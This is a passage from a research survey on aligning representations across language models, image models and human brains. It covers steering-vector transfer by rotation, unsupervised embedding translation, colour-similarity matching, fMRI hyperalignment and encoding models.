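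### One rotation for thousands of words

Murphy and Brostow used many more directions to test whether activations affect output in the same way across models. The Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations as words, gives every word a vector at a chosen layer. This vector is the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases, on average, the model's tendency to produce that word at that position or later. Murphy and Brostow call the set of these vectors the model's J-space. Because each vector measures how much a change in the activations raises the word's score, it transforms like a probe under a change of basis. They also use the vectors for steering, but probes and steering vectors transform the same way only if the models differ by a rotation.

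They first compared the angles between vectors for 1,456 common words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion weights. They used a version of CKA that corrects for the limited number of words. Between models of different families, average similarity rose from 0.50 in the first block of layers to 0.78 in late layers. When they shuffled the words of one model, similarity was 0.002.

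Some of this agreement comes from the output word vectors, which turn a model's final activations into a score for each word. The word vectors alone had a similarity of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow kept these vectors but replaced the trained blocks of layers with random ones, late-layer similarity was 0.57, so the trained blocks account for the rise from 0.57 to 0.78. Similarity was still 0.72 after they removed the influence of statistics about which words occur together, so those statistics explained little of the agreement. Ordinary activations agreed about as well, at 0.76. Similarity also increased with model size, but mostly among models with fewer than a billion weights.

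Similar angles don't guarantee that a vector from one model will work in another. To test this, Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words that shared no stems with the first set. They did this for 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 of the models. At middle depth, the transferred vector made its word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases. The figure was 91.7% for ridge regression and 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector.

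A steering vector for one word also affects other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow ranked these side effects on about 2,500 other words for each transferred vector, and correlated the ranking with that of the receiver's own vector. The correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for ridge in late layers, and 0.78 and 0.85 at middle depth. They therefore say that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering of the best linear map. This percentage is a ratio of two correlations, so it measures how well the pattern of side effects transfers rather than how strongly the vector steers. Most of ridge's advantage comes from rescaling each model's own axes, since doing this before rotating raised the correlations to 0.77 in late layers and 0.84 at middle depth.

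### From words to images

Murphy and Brostow then moved word vectors from language models into models that process images. For Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, they took the vector for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it and added it to the activity for a photograph of a dog. This steered Qwen3-VL to report an elephant. When they placed two dog photographs side by side and steered only one half, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. They also steered SDXL, an image generator, and 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never been trained on text.

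| Receiver | Measure | Rotation | Ridge | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from the classifiers | Rise in the word's score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

Rotations fitted on shuffled pairs had almost no effect in any of these tests. The scores in the last two rows are logarithms, measured relative to the other classes, so a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 20. Qwen3-VL's result depends on the strength of steering. The table gives each method at its best setting, but at the lower strength that works best for ridge, ridge leads by 85% to 72%.

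Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which could have caused the agreement. The ImageNet classifiers are therefore the more important test, and transfer between them partly worked. The rotated vectors had 20–23% of the effect of the receiving network's own vectors, and two thirds of the rise in a class's score was shared with closely related classes. A vector for one kind of dog, for instance, would mostly make the classifier favour dogs in general.

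It isn't clear why a rotation works so well. Part of the answer may be RMSNorm, which rescales every activation vector to the same length before a block uses it. Stretching the activation space unevenly would change this rescaling by different factors for different vectors, and no later matrix could undo the result. Murphy and Brostow proved that later weights can absorb only a rotation with uniform scaling, so the angles between activation vectors in such a model are a property of the function it computes. This result applies to each model separately, so it can't explain why two models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn about the same world.

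The agreement also has limits. When language models from different families were each steered with their own J-space vectors, the rankings of side effects correlated at about 0.45, compared with 0.62–0.68 for vectors taken from ordinary activations. When vectors were transferred from image classifiers to language models, activation vectors had 44% of the effect of the language model's own vectors, and J-space vectors had 20%. Some image models didn't share the J-space geometry at all. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. The J-spaces of these models matched those of language models less well than they did after the trained layers were replaced with random ones.

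## Translation without paired examples

Someone who has a database of embeddings, but not the texts or the model that produced them, has no paired examples for fitting a map. They can sometimes still translate the embeddings using only the arrangement of the points.

Researchers first tried this with words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word embeddings of different languages have similar geometries, and they used a dictionary of known translations to fit a linear map between them. By 2017, others had fitted maps without a dictionary, as Dar recounts in *mini-vec2vec* (2025). Some trained a map until a second network could no longer distinguish the mapped words from real words of the target language. Hoshen and Wolf used word frequencies and restarted their program 500 times to get past bad starting points. Words are easier to match than sentences because most words have a counterpart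 in the other language, whereas two collections of sentences may have none in common.

### Matching by shape

Churchland's proposal to fit one tetrahedron of faces onto another was a small case of matching by shape. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which builds on work that Facundo Mémoli published in 2011, extends the idea to any number of points. It uses only distances within each cloud. If points i and j in one cloud correspond to k and l in the other, the distance from i to j should be close to the distance from k to l. With D and D′ as the two tables of distances, the method looks for

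min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Γ_ik is the weight of the match between i and k, and every point in a cloud has the same total weight. RSA also compares two tables of distances, but it needs the items in the same order, which is exactly what is unknown here.

Suppose each cloud consists of the four corners of a square. Turning the square by 90 degrees or flipping it over leaves all the distances the same, so 8 of the 24 possible one-to-one pairings match the distances exactly, but only one of them is right. Picking one of the eight at random gets one corner right on average, which is no better than picking from all 24.

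An irregular quadrilateral doesn't have this problem. Let A be at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3) and D at (0, 1). The distances are 4 for AB, 5 for AC, 1 for AD, 3 for BC, 4.1 for BD and 4.5 for CD. Because they are all different, only the correct match makes the squared differences between matched distances add up to zero. The next best match swaps A and D, and its sum is only 0.59 because A and D are close together and so have similar distances to B and C. If the two clouds differed slightly, as real ones do, this swap would be the most likely mistake.

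A program can try every possible match for four points, but 93 points have more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible matches. Programs therefore start from many random guesses, improve each one step by step and keep the best result, which may not be the best possible match.

### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated the embeddings of whole passages between models without any known pairs. Their method, vec2vec, doesn't need a list of candidates that includes the right answer. It produces a new vector in the target model's space, in three steps:

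1. An input adapter, a small network specific to the source model, carries the embedding into a shared space.
2. A network that serves both models processes it there.
3. The target model's output adapter turns the result into an embedding of the target model. The source model's own output adapter should instead give back the original embedding.

Four kinds of loss guide the training:

| Loss | What it penalizes | What it helps to prevent |
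|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Translations that another network, the discriminator, can distinguish from the target model's real embeddings | Translations that lie where no real embeddings do |
| Reconstruction | Changes to an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model | Loss of information in the shared space |
| Cycle consistency | Changes to an embedding after translation to the other model and back | Different passages receiving the same translation |
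| Vector space preservation | Changes in the dot products between embeddings | Similar passages ending up far apart |

Further discriminators work in the shared space, where they push the two models' vectors to overlap.

The first three losses don't ensure that translation preserves meaning. A translator could turn passages about football into embeddings of recipes, and vice versa, and still produce a realistic cloud of embeddings and recover every original when translating back. The fourth loss penalizes this swap because football is closer to tennis than recipes are. If the two topics had the same distances to everything else, none of the losses would penalize the swap.

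Jha and colleagues tested the method without some of these parts when translating from one text model, gte, to another, gtr. The full method found the right passage 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0% when they left out cycle consistency, vector space preservation, the discriminators in the shared space or the tuning of the training settings.

### Results on questions, tweets and medical records

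For each translator, Jha and colleagues took two non-overlapping sets of a million passages each from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each model embedded only one of the sets. The main test used 65,536 other passages in batches of 8,192. A translation was correct if the nearest of the target model's 8,192 embeddings belonged to the same passage.

The experiments used five text models, which make 20 pairs when each direction of translation is counted separately. Three of the models, gte, e5 and Stella, share BERT as their base model. The table shows the range of accuracy across pairs, including tests of the same translators on tweets and medical records.

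| Texts | Candidates | Different base models, translated | Both based on BERT, translated | Both based on BERT, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The strongest evidence comes from the 14 pairs with different base models, where untranslated vectors had an accuracy of 0%. The six BERT pairs are a much weaker test of translation. Their untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly, presumably because the models had kept much of BERT's basis.

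On medical records, translation between e5 and the other BERT models lowered accuracy in both directions. From gte to e5, for example, accuracy was 98% without translation and 54% with it. For models with different bases, even the worst result was well above the chance level of 0.01%, but a translator trained on Wikipedia didn't transfer well to clinical language. For CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation.

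Average cosine similarity would have hidden some of these differences. From the model Granite to gte, vec2vec's translations had an average similarity of 0.87 to the correct embeddings, and 95% of them matched the right passage. Gromov-Wasserstein matching reached 0.85 but matched the right passage 0% of the time, even though Jha and colleagues gave it both models' embeddings of the same passages. This is probably because all of a model's embeddings share a large component, so even a wrong match can have a high similarity. Dar estimates that the average vector accounts for about 30–70% of an embedding's length.

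The results also mean that a stolen database of embeddings can expose private documents. In a small test, an existing text-recovery program recovered some information about as many as 80% of the emails for some pairs of models.

### Unstable training and a simpler map

Vec2vec is hard to train, and the published results come from the best of several training runs. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators for two related models and 15 for two unrelated ones. Within ten epochs, 14 of the translators for the related models reached 80% accuracy, compared with three for the unrelated models. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

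The method also needs plenty of data. With a million embeddings from each model, translation from gte to gtr was 92% accurate on one batch. With 50,000 from gte, accuracy was 81%, and with 10,000 it was 1%.

Dar replaced the whole system with a single matrix. His method, mini-vec2vec, creates its own provisional pairs:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and measure how similar the cluster centres are to one another within each model.
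2. Match the two sets of centres so that these similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times with new clusters, because single attempts are often partly wrong.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarities to the matched centres, as in relative representations. Pair it with the average of the 50 embeddings from the other model that have the most similar descriptions.
4. Fit a Procrustes rotation on these pairs, use it to find better pairs and fit again. Each new matrix is blended with the previous one, so the result is only approximately a rotation.

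Clusters are useful because two collections of text can cover the same topics without sharing a sentence. Mini-vec2vec reached 96–100% accuracy on the same 20 pairs of models, using about 26,000 embeddings from each model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Gromov-Wasserstein matching had therefore failed on these models because it couldn't find the match between the clouds of embeddings, not because the clouds had different shapes.

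The main exception was the pair gtr and gte, for which the method often settled on a poorer solution. Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20 for this pair, which made failures rarer, and even failed runs had an accuracy of about 90%. He tested only on Natural Questions, so it isn't known whether the simpler map would do better on medical records.

In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotate one cloud of representations until its dense regions overlap the other's, without pairing any points. They tested the method on pairs of image classifiers of the same design, using 1,024 images, and then stitched the classifiers together with the best rotation from 50 random starts.

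| Images | Rotation found by shape | Rotation fitted on 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 31.2% | 34.5% |

Smith and colleagues' experiments showed that stitching is a lenient test when there are only ten classes. The method often still needed some known pairs for CLIP and for word embeddings in different languages. Rotations that fit better also tended to give higher accuracy, so a user can often recognize a failed run without knowing any pairs, and start again. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that the method works better on representations with less symmetry.

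### Matching colours without their names

Two people can't compare their experiences of red directly, but each can judge how similar red looks to orange. *Is my “red” your “red”?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judgements are enough to match colours between groups of people. The researchers collected similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours. The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had a red-green deficiency. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. They then applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to pairs of groups and used the colour labels only to check the result.

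| Groups | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical and atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The failure to match the typical and atypical groups is surprising because their colour distances had a correlation of 0.66 in the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail. Matching probably failed because reddish and greenish colours are close together for the atypical group and far apart for the typical one. In simulations, matching accuracy ranged from chance to almost perfect for pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7. Matching by shape can therefore reveal a difference that a correlation obscures. But it can also fail almost completely when two structures agree in most respects, so a low matching rate doesn't measure how much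 they share.

An earlier study by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared people with language models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours, identified by the hex codes used in web design. The comparison also included LAB, a standard model of colour differences.

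| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with atypical colour vision | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's 91.4% comes from a comparison with the average ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, which are less noisy than the averages of 128 people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another. The comparison also used GPT-4's answers, and its internal representation of colour could be arranged differently.

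Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They don't conclude from GPT-4's result that it experiences colour. A person whose hues were symmetrically swapped, as in Locke's thought experiment, would also pass the test. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar objection to press reports about this research. He argues that two people could see every colour differently even if their experiences had the same structure.

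### How much a match has to share

Matching by shape works only if the two clouds represent similar collections of things. Both of vec2vec's training sets came from Natural Questions, and everyone in the colour studies judged the same 93 colours. If one set of passages had been entirely about sport and the other about cooking, the clouds would have had different shapes even if the same model had produced both.

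But the two systems don't have to agree on every detail. Picking one passage out of 8,192 takes 13 bits of information (2¹³ = 8,192), and a 64-token passage contains far more than that. Many passages in a random batch are about different topics, so a translation could lose much of the detail and still find the right one.

Some structures agree only at the coarse level. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compares how people judge materials by eye with how they describe them in words. Gromov-Wasserstein matching paired the visual and verbal structures by broad category but couldn't match individual items.

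## Aligning brains with each other and with artificial networks

Researchers can usually align brains using paired examples, without relying on the shape of the representations alone. For instance, when two people watch the same film, each moment provides a pair of activity patterns, one from each brain. Methods that fit maps on paired examples therefore work for brains too, although the recordings are noisy and capture only a small part of the neurons' activity.

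Most of these recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. These changes lag neural activity by several seconds. A person's activation vector at one moment is the list of values for all the voxels in some region.

### From shared anatomy to a shared space

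Researchers traditionally compare people's brains by stretching each scan to fit a standard atlas, so that a given voxel has the same anatomical location in everyone. This works for large regions, such as an area that responds strongly to faces, which lies in much the same place in most people. But finer distinctions, such as those between two kinds of animal, depend on the pattern across neighbouring voxels. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, point out that nobody had found a consistent arrangement of these fine patterns across brains.

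Their solution, hyperalignment, treats the voxels as the axes of a high-dimensional space and rotates each person's space until the patterns for the same moment nearly coincide. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used 500 voxels from each side of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize objects. The method has four steps:

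1. Take two people and find the Procrustes rotation that brings the second person's patterns as close as possible to the first person's, moment by moment.
2. Average the two, rotate a third person's patterns onto the average, and continue in this way with everyone else.
3. Rotate each person's original patterns onto the average from this first pass, and compute a new average.
4. Find each person's rotation onto the new average, and keep it for use on other recordings from the same voxels.

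Each axis of the shared space is a weighted sum of voxels, with different weights in each person, so it no longer corresponds to a single voxel.

Haxby and colleagues tested the method by fitting the rotations on one half of the film and using 18-second segments from the other half. They compared one person's response to a segment with the other people's average responses to that segment and to more than 1,000 others, and checked whether the average for the same segment matched best. In separate sessions, the participants looked at still pictures of either faces and objects, or animals. A classifier trained on other people's responses then predicted which category a participant was looking at.

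| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Trained on others, matched by anatomy | Trained on others, hyperaligned | Trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | Under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | Not possible |
| Seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's data worked as well as one trained on the person's own. It couldn't tell men's faces from women's, but the alignment probably didn't cause this, because classifiers trained on the same person made similar errors. *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* reports a similar gain for finger movements, where accuracy was 46.0% with anatomical matching, 88.8% with hyperalignment and 94.7% with the person's own data.

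Haxby and colleagues reduced the shared space from 1,000 dimensions to 35 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they couldn't replace the film with the still pictures. Rotations fitted on the pictures worked for those pictures but not for the film, presumably because a few categories of picture evoke only a small part of the patterns that the region can produce.

A rotation doesn't change distances, so hyperalignment within a fixed region can't raise an RSA score. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for the whole cortex that works on small overlapping patches and can move information from one patch to its neighbours. This raised the correlation between different people's distances within a patch by 46–75%. Two people may therefore make the same distinctions in slightly different places, and RSA on anatomically matched patches would count this as a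 difference in representation. Average accuracy on film segments rose from 1.0% to 13.7%, with chance below 0.1%. Both accuracies are low because a small patch contains much less information than the whole ventral temporal cortex.

Participants don't have to watch the same film for another version of hyperalignment, which describes each voxel by how strongly its activity correlates with activity elsewhere in the same brain. Researchers can also measure these correlations while people rest. Using correlations from the film recordings, this version reached 10.4% on the film segments. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* describes an attempt to align people's representations of words without any known pairs. The result was close to the best score possible with known pairs for several pairs of people, but near zero for others. Matching by shape also tended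 to either succeed or fail completely with text models and colours.

### The shared response model

Hyperalignment rotates everything in a recording into the shared space, including the noise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, instead assume from the start that people have only a limited number of responses in common. For person i, let Xᵢ be the table of activity, this time with a row for each voxel and a column for each moment. The model is

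Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ

where S gives the strengths of k shared features at each moment and is the same for everyone. Wᵢ has a column for each feature, which gives the pattern that this feature produces in person i's voxels. These columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Eᵢ is whatever remains.

Suppose one shared feature has a strength of 10 at some moment. Its pattern is (0.6, 0.8) in one person and (0.8, −0.6) in another, so the activity across two voxels is (6, 8) in the first person and (8, −6) in the second. These vectors are at right angles and look unrelated, but the dot product of each with that person's own pattern is 10. If the first person's activity were (6.8, 7.4), the dot product would still be 10. The model assigns the difference to E₁, whether it is noise or something that only this person noticed in the film.

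Nobody knows S or the Wᵢ in advance, so a program starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. It computes S as the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ over all the people, then holds S fixed and finds the best Wᵢ for each person by applying the Procrustes solution to XᵢSᵀ. The full model also estimates how noisy each person's recording is.

To add a new person, researchers need only that person's responses to the same film. They keep S fixed and solve for the new person's W. The product WᵢWⱼᵀXⱼ maps the shared part of person j's activity onto person i's voxels.

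Chen and colleagues split 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock* into two groups and correlated the groups' average brain activity. With anatomical matching, the correlation was 0.26. Blurring the scans raised the correlation by hiding small mismatches in location. A model with 50 shared features gave a correlation 33% higher than the one from the strongest blurring they tried.

The model can also reveal differences between people. Forty people listened to a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Beforehand, half received background information favouring one interpretation, and half received information favouring the other. A classifier using the original brain activity identified a new listener's group with 72% accuracy. Chen and colleagues subtracted the response that all listeners shared, then fitted a second model within each group to remove responses specific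 to individuals. Together, these steps raised accuracy to 82%, but neither improved it alone. The standard errors were 4 to 6 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Decoders that move between people

Some decoders turn brain activity into running text. In one that Tang and colleagues described in 2023, a language model generates possible continuations word by word. A second model predicts the brain activity each one would cause, and the program keeps those that best fit the recording. Training such a decoder takes many hours of recordings from the person who will use it. This is a serious obstacle for people who have lost the ability to speak, since many also have trouble understanding speech.

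In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2025) trained decoders on reference participants and applied them to a new person. To do this, they fitted a map between the new person's brain and the reference brains, using responses to the same stories or silent films. The decoded text was similar in meaning to what the new person heard, even when the map came from silent films. This could only work if seeing an event and hearing about it evoke partly the same patterns. The method recovers the gist rather than the exact words, because it works from meaning and because several words go by during each fMRI image.

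*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes a related use of silent films. The researchers trained a model on five hours of stories to predict brain activity, then used the films to transfer it to new people and map where their brains represent different meanings. This could help map the brains of children, and of patients who can't follow a story.

Other people's data probably helps more when the new person can provide little of their own. *NeuroFusion*, which reconstructs the images a person sees, uses a network trained on several fMRI datasets and retrains only the layers specific to each person. With as little as 25% of the training data, this did as well as or better than training a whole model from scratch. But *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) recommends recording more from each person instead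 of recording more people. Each of that study's eight participants provided 13.5 hours of data, and someone with that much has less to gain from other people's data than someone with an hour or two.

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded what people saw rather than heard. Six people watched short videos in a scanner. For each person, Horikawa used ridge regression to map brain activity to the features a language model computes from a written caption of the video. To turn the decoded features into text, a program starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it 100 times. Each time, a second language model suggests words to add or replace, and the program keeps the versions whose features best match the decoded ones.

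The finished descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. Some mentioned the wrong objects but still conveyed that several things were interacting. The method also produced descriptions of videos that people were remembering rather than watching.

A language model might write a coherent sentence regardless of what the brain activity contained. Horikawa tested this by shuffling the words of the descriptions, which can turn "a bird eats a snake" into "a snake eats a bird". The shuffled versions matched the decoded features less well, even when only the nouns were swapped. When Horikawa trained the mapping on captions with shuffled words, the program produced incoherent text, although it still used the same language model. At least some of the information about who did what to whom must therefore have come from the brain. Horikawa obtained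 structured descriptions even without using activity from the brain's main language areas. The method needs a lot of data from each participant, because Horikawa trained it separately for each person and averaged brain activity over five viewings of each test video.

In all these studies of transfer, researchers computed the link between people from their brain activity. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model's embeddings as the link in *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*. They recorded spontaneous conversations between five pairs of epilepsy patients through electrodes placed directly on the brain, which record quickly enough to follow single words. A word's embedding in context predicted activity in the speaker's brain before the speaker said the word and in the listener's brain afterwards. This method can detect only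 the part of the exchange that the embeddings represent. For example, a language model that reads a transcript has no access to tone of voice.

### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

Zada and colleagues used encoding models, which predict brain activity from a network's activations and are also the main tool for comparing brains with artificial networks. Of the 25 fMRI studies that López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 22 used encoding models. Researchers give a person and a network the same texts or images, fit a linear map from the network's activations to each voxel or neuron, and test the map's predictions on new inputs. This measures linear predictivity with a brain as the target, often as a correlation.

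Even a perfect model can't predict the noise in neural responses. Suppose researchers show the same images twice and a neuron's two sets of responses correlate at 0.81. This figure, called the reliability, estimates the share of the variance that the images cause. A model that predicted this share perfectly would correlate with the measured responses at √0.81 = 0.9, which is the noise ceiling. If a real model's correlation is 0.6, dividing it by the ceiling gives 0.67. Squaring that gives 0.44, so the model explains 44% of the variance it could explain, compared with 36% of the total.

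In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting activity in a monkey's visual cortex. This suggested that engineers were finding the brain's solutions without trying to. López-Cardona and colleagues describe similar evidence for language. For example, Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of a language model's size, so each tenfold increase in size improves them by about the same amount.

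Among the best models, performance is less closely related to brain alignment. Hosseini and colleagues found that language models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity about as well as models trained on billions. Getting better at predicting text beyond that point did not make the models better at predicting brain activity. In vision, Linsley and colleagues argued in 2025 that better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) interpret the weaker relation as a sign that recent networks improve by solving tasks in ways that need not resemble the brain's.

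The earlier rise may also have occurred simply because larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more input variables. Even untrained networks can predict some brain activity, because their activations still depend on the input. Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained copies of the same size and design. After they subtracted what the untrained copies could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

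Merlin and Toneva partly answer the objection from dimensionality. After controlling for single-word information and skill at next-word prediction, they still found that language models predicted activity in the brain's language regions. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that bigger models are more like brains than against the claim that trained models and brains have something in common.

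Brains and artificial networks may share content without computing it in the same way. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that a language model's embeddings of written captions predict activity across the higher visual areas of people looking at the corresponding photographs. The language model received only the captions, so it can't have gone through the steps the visual system uses to extract a scene from light.

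### Another animal as the yardstick

An encoding model's score also depends on how flexible its map to the brain is allowed to be. A model of vision should describe a species, but researchers record from individuals, who differ. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that estimated neuron counts in the human neocortex vary between people by up to a factor of two. A test that required every unit of a model to match one neuron would probably reject even a second human brain. But a very flexible map can make a model look similar to a brain by adjusting it more than any other brain would need.

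Thobani and colleagues therefore want to compare models with brains using the same maps that work between brains. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. These functions can map responses between any two animals in both directions, so the mapping between a model and a brain has to work in both directions too.

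Nobody can search through every possible set of functions, so they compared a few familiar ones. A good map should make the same brain area look similar in different animals while keeping different areas apart. They measured this with the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals, and b is the average dissimilarity between recordings of different areas. A very strict map might find little in common between any two recordings, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, which gives a score of only 0.11. A very flexible map might make everything look alike, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for a score of 0.5. A map with a = 0.15 and b = 0.6 would beat both, at 0.75.

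Thobani and colleagues first studied artificial "animals", which were copies of a network model of mouse vision that differed only in their random seed. Linear maps between the copies worked well for the summed inputs to each layer's nonlinearity but only moderately well for its outputs.

The nonlinearity was softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. Suppose that for three images the sums are −2, 0 and 2 in one copy's unit and 2, 0 and −2 in another copy's unit. Multiplying by −1 turns one set into the other. After softplus, the values are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first copy and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second, and no straight line passes through all three pairs. Thobani and colleagues' zippering transform undoes the softplus, applies a linear map and then applies softplus again, which gives an exact match here.

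In the simulated population, this transform was about as accurate as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and it separated the layers better. Soft matching of single units had the lowest accuracy and separated the layers poorly, so strictness alone didn't make a comparison better at telling layers apart.

The results for real brains were similar but less clear. The mouse data came from 31 animals that viewed 118 stimuli, with responses averaged over 50 trials. Neurons don't have a known softplus to undo, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximation, which still predicted another mouse's activity better than a linear map did. For people who viewed 1,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, ridge regression worked best and zippering brought no noticeable gain, perhaps because each voxel combines so many neurons. Soft matching again did badly in both species. These comparisons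 show which of the tested maps is best, but a stricter, untested map might work equally well.

Soni and colleagues and Ahlert and colleagues both found in 2024 that the choice of similarity score changes how models rank in their similarity to brains. One disputed case is a topographic network, whose training encourages units with similar responses to lie close together, as neurons in the visual cortex do. It had looked no more brain-like than ordinary networks when researchers fitted a linear map from the network to the brain, but more brain-like when they matched single units. When Thobani and colleagues also fitted the linear map from the brain to the network, the networks differed strongly in that direction and the topographic one did best, so the disagreement came partly from testing only one direction.

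### Predicting the network from the brain

Linear predictivity is measured in one direction, so a network can predict a brain area perfectly and still contain many features that the area lacks. Researchers have found that artificial networks predict neurons in the visual cortex much better than those neurons predict the networks.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce this asymmetry through training. They used recordings made at 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while macaques viewed 3,200 images. Their networks learned from unlabelled photographs and never received neural data.

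They changed how each network's variance is spread over directions in activation space. If λᵢ is the variance along the direction with the i-th largest variance, many networks and brains roughly follow

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 0.5, the tenth direction has about a third as much variance as the first, and with α = 1 it has a tenth. Kostousov and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value.

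In the networks with the largest α, the share of explainable variance that the neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. The harmonic mean 2FR/(F + R) combines this share, R, with F, the share that the network predicts in the neurons, and stays low if either is low. It rose from about 20% to 31%. With R at 29%, a mean of 31% implies that F was only about 33%. F had been higher before the change, so F and R drew closer partly because the network became worse at predicting the neurons.

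It isn't clear that the networks became more like brains. A larger α concentrates variance in fewer dimensions, which should make a network easier to predict from any recording. Also, 168 sites can't capture everything that the inferotemporal cortex represents, so a feature they fail to predict may exist in unrecorded neurons. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their own two-way comparison.

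### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues looked for a test that would separate networks with similar scores. They compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models trained without labels, scored highest overall by both RSA and linear predictivity. But for most brain regions, several very different networks scored within the margin of uncertainty of the best one.

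The best networks predicted almost every brain region at least as well as another person's brain did, as measured by linear predictivity. This doesn't show that networks resemble a person's brain more than another brain does. One person's fMRI recording is noisy, so it predicts someone else's poorly, while a network's activations contain no measurement noise. When Höfling and colleagues used the average of the other nine people as the predictor instead, the brain-to-brain benchmark was substantially higher.

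Their new test uses a region's whole pattern of similarities. For example, they compare one person's primary visual cortex with each of another person's visual regions. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for the same region, 0.7 for the next stage of processing and 0.2 for a much later stage. A network layer that scores 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 against those regions looks like a good model of the primary visual cortex if one checks only the first score. But the layer's scores rise across the three regions while the cortex's scores fall, and the correlation between the two lists is −0.97.

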